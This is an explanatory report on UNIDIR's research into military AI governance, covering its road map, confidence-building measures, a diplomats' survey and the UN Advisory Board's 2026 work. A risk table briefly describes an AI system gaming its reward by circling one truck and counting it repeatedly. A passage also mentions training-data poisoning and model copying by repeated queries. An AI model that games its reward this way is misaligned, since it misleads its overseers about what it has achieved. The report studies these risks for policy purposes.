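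They describe a correspondingly broad range of uses. AI can suggest plans to commanders, search surveillance footage, steer uncrewed vehicles that have lost radio contact, predict when equipment will break down, create realistic opponents for training and help with recruitment or medical diagnosis. The authors also suggest that AI could help commanders obey international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. For example, it might combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to advise whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm. They cite no trial in which this worked.

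Several of the technical risks also appear in the earlier reports. According to the paper, a system that passes its tests for the desert may not perform as well in snow, and this problem could spread as allies share models and training data. Biased data might lead a drone to treat a civilian man as a fighter because most fighters in its training images were men. Attackers can corrupt the training data, deceive the sensors, overload the system with requests or copy the model by querying it repeatedly.

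The security risks are more speculative. If two opposing systems react to each other within microseconds, a crisis could escalate before anyone can stop it, which some analysts call a "flash war". The authors thought AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would make this more plausible. They described agents as "on the horizon", but people were already using them widely by late 2026. The authors also worried that armed forces would skip tests for fear of falling behind, and that armed groups would adapt commercial AI.

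The ten-step road map assigns each recommendation to someone:

1. UN member States should set up a UN process on military AI. It could agree on principles, turn them into voluntary norms, develop confidence-building measures, involve companies and civil society, and help States that lack expertise.
2. Regional organisations should discuss military AI and adapt measures to local conditions.
3. Regions should exchange lessons with one another.
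4. Governments should write national strategies, including which uses to avoid.
5. They should create permanent oversight bodies and add AI checks to procurement and legal reviews.
6. They should keep records, investigate accidents and make commanders answerable for the AI systems under their command.
7. Defence organisations and regulators should collect representative data and keep it secure.
8. Defence organisations and contractors should manage risks from a system's design to its retirement.
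9. Armed forces should train personnel in what AI can do, how it was tested and what the law requires.
10. They should revise their doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement.

Seven of the ten steps are for individual countries, which could start without waiting for agreement at the UN. That is sensible, because the road map says consensus would be difficult. Steps 7 and 8 would also help with the foggy camera problem by requiring more varied data and fresh checks as conditions change. But the road map has no timetable or costs, and it doesn't specify which test results would oblige an army to withdraw a system.

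The road map's subtitle describes it as "evidence-based", and the evidence is largely UNIDIR's own. Apart from UN documents, presentations and event pages, the reference list contains 18 UNIDIR publications and one from outside, *Bytes and Battles*, which two UNIDIR researchers wrote. The road map is a synthesis of earlier work, so it naturally cites that work, but it does little to test it against other people's findings. UNIDIR would also be well placed to assist the UN process in step 1, since it already runs training and brings governments together with companies.

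The acknowledgements list Microsoft as a supporter of the Security and Technology Programme, alongside Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. The authors credit the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with widening the debate beyond autonomous weapons. Many people outside UNIDIR would agree, but the countries that hosted those summits, the Netherlands and South Korea, are both among the programme's supporters.

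### Work published in 2026

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) draws on regional consultations from 2025 to examine how States could put the principles of responsible AI into practice. It covers assurance (the evidence that a system is safe enough to use), incident response and crisis management. It also records what States thought of the REAIM process three years after the first summit.

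UNIDIR has also extended the work to companies. By September 2026 its website listed a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, along with the AI Policy Portal, UNIDIR's public database of national policies. If governments publish the strategies that the road map recommends, the portal could make them easier to compare. In July 2026 the institute released a report on the convergence of quantum technology and AI in defence.

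### Use in the UN talks

UNIDIR presents its research to diplomats. On 29 September 2021 it held an online side event to the expert group's meetings, where Holland Michel and Aude Billard, a professor at the Swiss university EPFL, discussed how to make autonomous weapons more predictable. The July 2025 study by Persi Paoli and colleagues is filed under resolution 79/239 among the UN's documents for that year's First Committee, the General Assembly committee on disarmament.

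It is much harder to show that the research changed what governments agreed. The expert group's 2019 report mentioned bias in training data, a year after UNIDIR published a study of algorithmic bias, but many others were raising the issue by then. The summary by the chair of the group's 2020 session referred to "reliability and predictability", which States had discussed for years. Ideas also reach the group from elsewhere. Puscas noted that the same summary contained three kinds of limit on autonomous weapons, covering the weapon, its environment and its interaction with people, and that a 2020 report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed a similar scheme.

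UNIDIR's influence is therefore easiest to see in the shared terms and background knowledge it supplies. The exercises provided these almost by design, because they brought together government nominees and independent experts from dozens of countries.

### Between a ban and existing law

Campaigners for new law draw stronger conclusions than UNIDIR from the same technical problems. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* calls for a legal duty to make autonomous weapons explicable, which would rule out some kinds of system. The foggy camera might fail that test if nobody could explain its choices. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues for a binding treaty with strong data protection, because such weapons may depend on collecting personal data on a large scale. UNIDIR's researchers treat data quality mainly as a question of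 whether a system works and complies with the law of war, while Privacy International is also concerned with the surveillance needed to make it work.

Other States and lawyers start from existing law. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a Lieber Institute post published at the US military academy at West Point, asks whether an AI process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating, meaning able to separate military targets from civilians as the law requires. On this approach, lawyers could reject the camera without a new treaty if it failed to make that distinction.

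In the 2025 report, Persi Paoli and colleagues describe both positions without endorsing either. They propose starting with principles and voluntary norms, and add that these would not prevent States from negotiating binding rules for particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. They also note the Secretary-General's firm opposition to letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions, but do not adopt it. Under a standard disclaimer, they alone are responsible for the views expressed, which do not commit UNIDIR or the UN.

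This neutrality helps UNIDIR work with governments that disagree, but the proposed order of work is a political choice. Supporters of a ban could object that years of discussing voluntary norms would delay a treaty, while people satisfied with existing law might see the norms as a first step towards a treaty.

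## Confidence-building measures for military AI, and how they reach the Board

The voluntary steps in UNIDIR's 2025 road map include confidence-building measures, in which States share information, communicate or cooperate so they are less likely to misjudge one another. UNIDIR has studied such measures for AI since 2022, and the Board addressed them in its 2026 advice to the Secretary-General.

### How the measures work in older fields

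Some of the best-known measures date from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted military activities in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 States agreed to notify one another of major military activities and let others observe them, on a voluntary basis. Without notice, other States can mistake an exercise for preparations to invade.

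*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) sorts existing measures into three types. Transparency measures provide information, cooperation measures set up contacts and joint work, and constraint measures limit what a State does. The Vienna Document of 1999, for example, limited how often European States could hold very large exercises. Constraints are the rarest type in worldwide agreements.

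Cyberspace has no troop movements to observe, so States rely more on contacts. Governments can nominate diplomatic, policy and technical officials for a global UN directory. A government that traces an attack to computers in another country can use the directory to find someone to ask. States may not use a measure they have agreed on, and *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the think tank interface, treats agreement and implementation as separate steps. It examines each of the 16 cyber measures of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

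The Biological Weapons Convention shows how implementation can fail. Its members are supposed to submit forms on matters such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, but many do so irregularly or not at all. UNIDIR experts whom Puscas consulted blamed unwillingness more than a shortage of trained staff. Honest mistakes can also make other States more suspicious, for example if a rushed official submits a form that contradicts public information about the country's biotech industry.

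AI is harder still. Inspectors can count tanks, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update can change how both behave overnight. As CNAS (2021) pointed out, AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike missiles or submarines. Much of it has both civilian and military uses, so a full declaration of relevant systems would cover a large part of the civilian economy. States also have good reason to hide how well their systems perform, because an enemy could exploit any weakness it learned about.

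Romansky (2025) argued in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* that these features also encourage the belief that States must trade off law and ethics against security, and that this belief has contributed to deadlock in international talks. Romansky presented confidence-building measures as a way forward.

### Puscas's research from 2022 to 2024

Ioana Puscas opened UNIDIR's project on confidence-building measures with a framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Puscas argued that national AI strategies and the UN talks on autonomous weapons could not deal with all the risks of military AI. Most States had no strategy, and a careful strategy offers limited protection if rival States have lower standards. The weapons talks covered only part of military AI and had divided governments.

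According to the paper, confidence-building measures do not remove the causes of a conflict or replace treaties, and States may apply them selectively, use them to deceive or drop them after a change in domestic politics. But some governments join because the measures are voluntary. As one model, Puscas described an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. It would set rules of behaviour for autonomous systems, provide for sharing information about their deployment and give armed forces a channel for consultation.

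The next step was to identify the risks the measures should address. In *AI and International Security*, Puscas (2023) drew on technical literature and interviews with seven experts to divide the risks into two groups: those of the technology itself and those it creates for global security.

| Group | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology | Safety | A system rewarded for finding military trucks circles one truck and counts it repeatedly |
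| AI technology | Cybersecurity | An attacker queries a model often enough to copy it |
| AI technology | Human–machine interaction | An operator who has come to trust a system reacts too late when it fails |
| Global security | Miscalculation | A faulty intelligence tool leads commanders to misread an opponent |
| Global security | Escalation | A decision-support system prompts commanders to use more force |
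| Global security | Proliferation | An armed group adapts widely available AI software |

The types of risk overlap, because a safety failure can cause a miscalculation and then an escalation. Puscas did not rank them and left governments to choose their priorities.

At a closed workshop at the end of May 2024, UNIDIR presented diplomats from all the UN's regional groups with ten possible measures, which Puscas had drawn up and divided into 16 options. The diplomats gave each option two scores from 1 (none) to 4 (high), one for acceptability, meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and one for impact, meaning the benefit they expected. The table shows the average scores for 11 of the options.

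| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Fund training for legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
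| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Start a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas called the results illustrative and did not publish the number of States that took part, so small differences mean little and the highest and lowest scores are more informative. Diplomats expected the most benefit from agreed principles for the riskiest uses, which could include a promise not to use AI in certain areas. They found a national strategy easier to accept, which commits a government to much less. New bodies scored worst, perhaps because they could duplicate existing talks and small delegations would struggle to staff them.

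The survey had no option that directly covered crisis lines or incident notifications, both obvious tools, although some diplomats raised incident reporting in the discussion.

UNIDIR has continued to discuss the subject with outsiders, and held an exchange on good practices with a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is involved in unofficial dialogue between the United States and China (UNIDIR, 2026). Miotto argued in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that States inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on that regional agreement to make military AI more predictable.

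### A drone crosses a border

A scenario in Puscas's 2023 report shows what such measures could achieve. A drone watching a contested border steers by camera as well as satellite navigation, in case an enemy jams the satellite signal. The camera software was trained on the drone's own footage and on simulated flights. Over a confusing landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, the software fails and the drone flies into the neighbouring country at a time of high tension. The neighbour may see this as an attack and respond with force.

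In an incident notification, the owner could explain that the drone was off course and say where it was heading and whether it was armed. If the owner had also announced surveillance flights in advance, the neighbour would have less reason to suspect an attack. But the owner must notice the error before sending a notification, and a drone that has miscalculated its position may report that it is still on the owner's side of the border.

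A communication channel would let the neighbour ask about the drone as soon as it appeared on radar. Whoever answered would need to find out quickly whether the operators could recall it, so the technical contacts in the UN's cyber directory are a useful model. But a phone call takes minutes, which is too slow if an automated air-defence system fires within seconds.

A shared testing standard would help before the drone took off. It could require the owner to test the camera navigation over similar terrain with the satellite signal jammed, and to program the drone to turn back if it got lost. After an incident, the neighbour could ask whether the owner had done those tests.

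None of these measures could prove that the crossing was an accident. The owner could send the drone across deliberately, report a malfunction within minutes and answer every call. Flight logs might help, but the owner would choose which ones to release and could alter them. The software might be too secret to share. A test certificate would not prove that the drone was running the version that had passed. A standard procedure for reporting errors could even make it easier to pass off a deliberate crossing as a malfunction.

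In 2013 a UN expert group on outer space suggested asking who could confirm that a State had carried out each measure. Here the neighbour could confirm that a warning had arrived and, over several years, whether the owner's warnings had generally been accurate. A good record might persuade the neighbour to check before shooting, though it could not show what the owner intended.

### What the Board has made of the research

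The Secretary-General asked the Board to spend 2026 and 2027 on confidence-building measures across international security, including nuclear risks, conventional arms and new technologies. Puscas briefed the Board on military AI, drawing on lessons from cyber, space and biological security. Puscas also cited surveys of States on the measures' impact and political viability. This description fits the 2024 exercise.

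In its interim findings, according to the United Nations, the Board raised three questions about measures for military AI. It asked whether they should target safety risks, security risks or both; which actors they should apply to; and which outcomes they should try to prevent. The possible tools it listed were:

- voluntary declarations and other information-sharing;
- incident notifications and communication channels;
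- common terminology and standards for testing;
- structured dialogue between States;
- help for States with less technical expertise.

Much of this matches UNIDIR's work. In 2024 Puscas asked "Build confidence about what exactly?" and which actors should take part, and the 2023 classification separated safety from cybersecurity. Most of the tools also appear in Puscas's typology or list of options, but they are standard in the field, so the Board did not necessarily take them from UNIDIR. Nicholas Ritchie, one of the trustees, also recommended learning from incident-prevention mechanisms and crisis channels.

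The Board's list of AI tools includes nothing like agreed principles for the riskiest uses, the option diplomats had rated highest for impact. The published summary of Puscas's briefing also mentions transparency and cooperation measures but not constraints. The Board may simply be realistic, since it expects measures for new technologies to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term. But it could base a proposed constraint on its own earlier position. In 2025, according to the United Nations, the Board had called human involvement and control in nuclear decisions essential.

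In other respects the Board went further than Puscas's studies. Like Ritchie, it treated AI as part of sociotechnical systems, and it warned that one failure in such a system can set off others. It wanted ways to build trust between governments and companies, and incentives for companies to help design confidence-building measures. It also saw a distinctive role for the UN in bringing States together on military AI, whereas some diplomats at the 2024 workshop had questioned whether the UN should be the main forum.

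Thompson Chengeta, the trustee who specialises in law and AI, argued for starting with existing international law. In his view, compliance is itself a confidence-building measure because it shows that a State is trustworthy, and small technical gestures cannot restore trust after a serious breach. In the drone example, a neighbour is unlikely to believe a report of a navigation error from a State that regularly violates its airspace. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a secret AI system complies with the law, and States disagree about whether existing law is sufficient.

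The Board also warned that unequal technical capacity could produce a "two-tiered architecture", in which some States cannot carry out the measures. A country with few AI specialists might be unable to judge a detailed test report on its neighbour's drone. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, also identified the widening capacity gap as a priority. Training would help, but the poor response to the biological weapons forms suggests that it will not be enough where governments are unwilling to share information.

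### Advice from an institute that the Board governs

The Board has both taken UNIDIR's advice and recommended work for it, including a database of good practices. In 2025, the Board urged States to fund that database. It also recommended that States agree on how to categorise the risks of new technologies, as a basis for regulation or confidence-building measures. UNIDIR had published such a classification for AI in 2023.

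This has practical advantages. The Board's two sessions in 2026 lasted three days each, while Puscas had spent years on the subject and had asked diplomats what their governments might accept. A common database could save smaller States from gathering the same information themselves. Besides seeking resources for its own institute, the Board asked in 2025 that the Office for Disarmament Affairs receive resources for training.

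The Board may hear too narrow a range of advice. UNIDIR can define the options, brief the Board on them and then receive money to develop the ones the Board recommends. The Director, who has to raise UNIDIR's funds, also sits on the Board. Other members may be reluctant to criticise research they oversee or to suggest giving the work to another institution. The database may well belong at UNIDIR, but the published recommendation does not compare it with other hosts or mention a possible conflict of interest.

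Outside experts reduce this risk. Of the eight invited speakers the United Nations listed for 2026, only Puscas came from UNIDIR. The others included Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and Mely Caballero-Anthony of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. For the Board's 2024–2025 study of new technologies, the United Nations listed eight speakers from academia and civil society, none from UNIDIR. They included Yi Zeng, who leads an AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the international lawyers Nehal Bhuta and Mary Ellen O'Connell.

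The range of speakers on military AI was much narrower in 2026. Puscas was the only invited speaker on the subject, and the other presentation focused on AI came from Chengeta, a trustee. Neither year's list of speakers includes anyone from an AI company, although the Board considers industry central to innovation. The Board could still hear from a company or another research group at its session in January 2027.

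### Voluntary measures and binding rules

Some states worry that confidence-building measures, like voluntary norms, could delay a treaty. In the 2022 talks on autonomous weapons, ten delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, stressed that such measures must not replace binding rules. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, made the same point. Türkiye preferred to prioritize the measures. The United Kingdom argued that a treaty could not adequately reduce risk and build confidence, but said that the measures did not rule out a treaty.

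Puscas found that States' views on the measures generally followed their positions on a treaty. This may explain the moderate scores for a code of conduct, since a government campaigning for a treaty might weaken its case by promoting a voluntary code.

The Board replied that measures for new technologies should complement existing frameworks, not replace them. This answers only part of the objection, because there is no treaty on military AI for them to complement. A government could adopt every tool on the Board's list and still block negotiations. But dropping the voluntary measures would not force that government to negotiate, and it would leave the neighbouring state in the drone example with no one to call in the meantime.

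Some of the Board's findings strengthen the case for a treaty. Its members concluded that confidence-building measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, and can be more effective within a wider political process. Puscas noted in the framing paper that the measures for biological weapons and outer space exist alongside treaties. But the Board also found that such measures weaken if States abandon the agreement they are linked to.

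The Board plans to develop detailed recommendations in January 2027 and deliver its final report in June. States already have one forum for discussing the results. In 2025, according to SIPRI, the General Assembly agreed to convene informal exchanges on the security implications of military AI, and the first took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to develop common norms.
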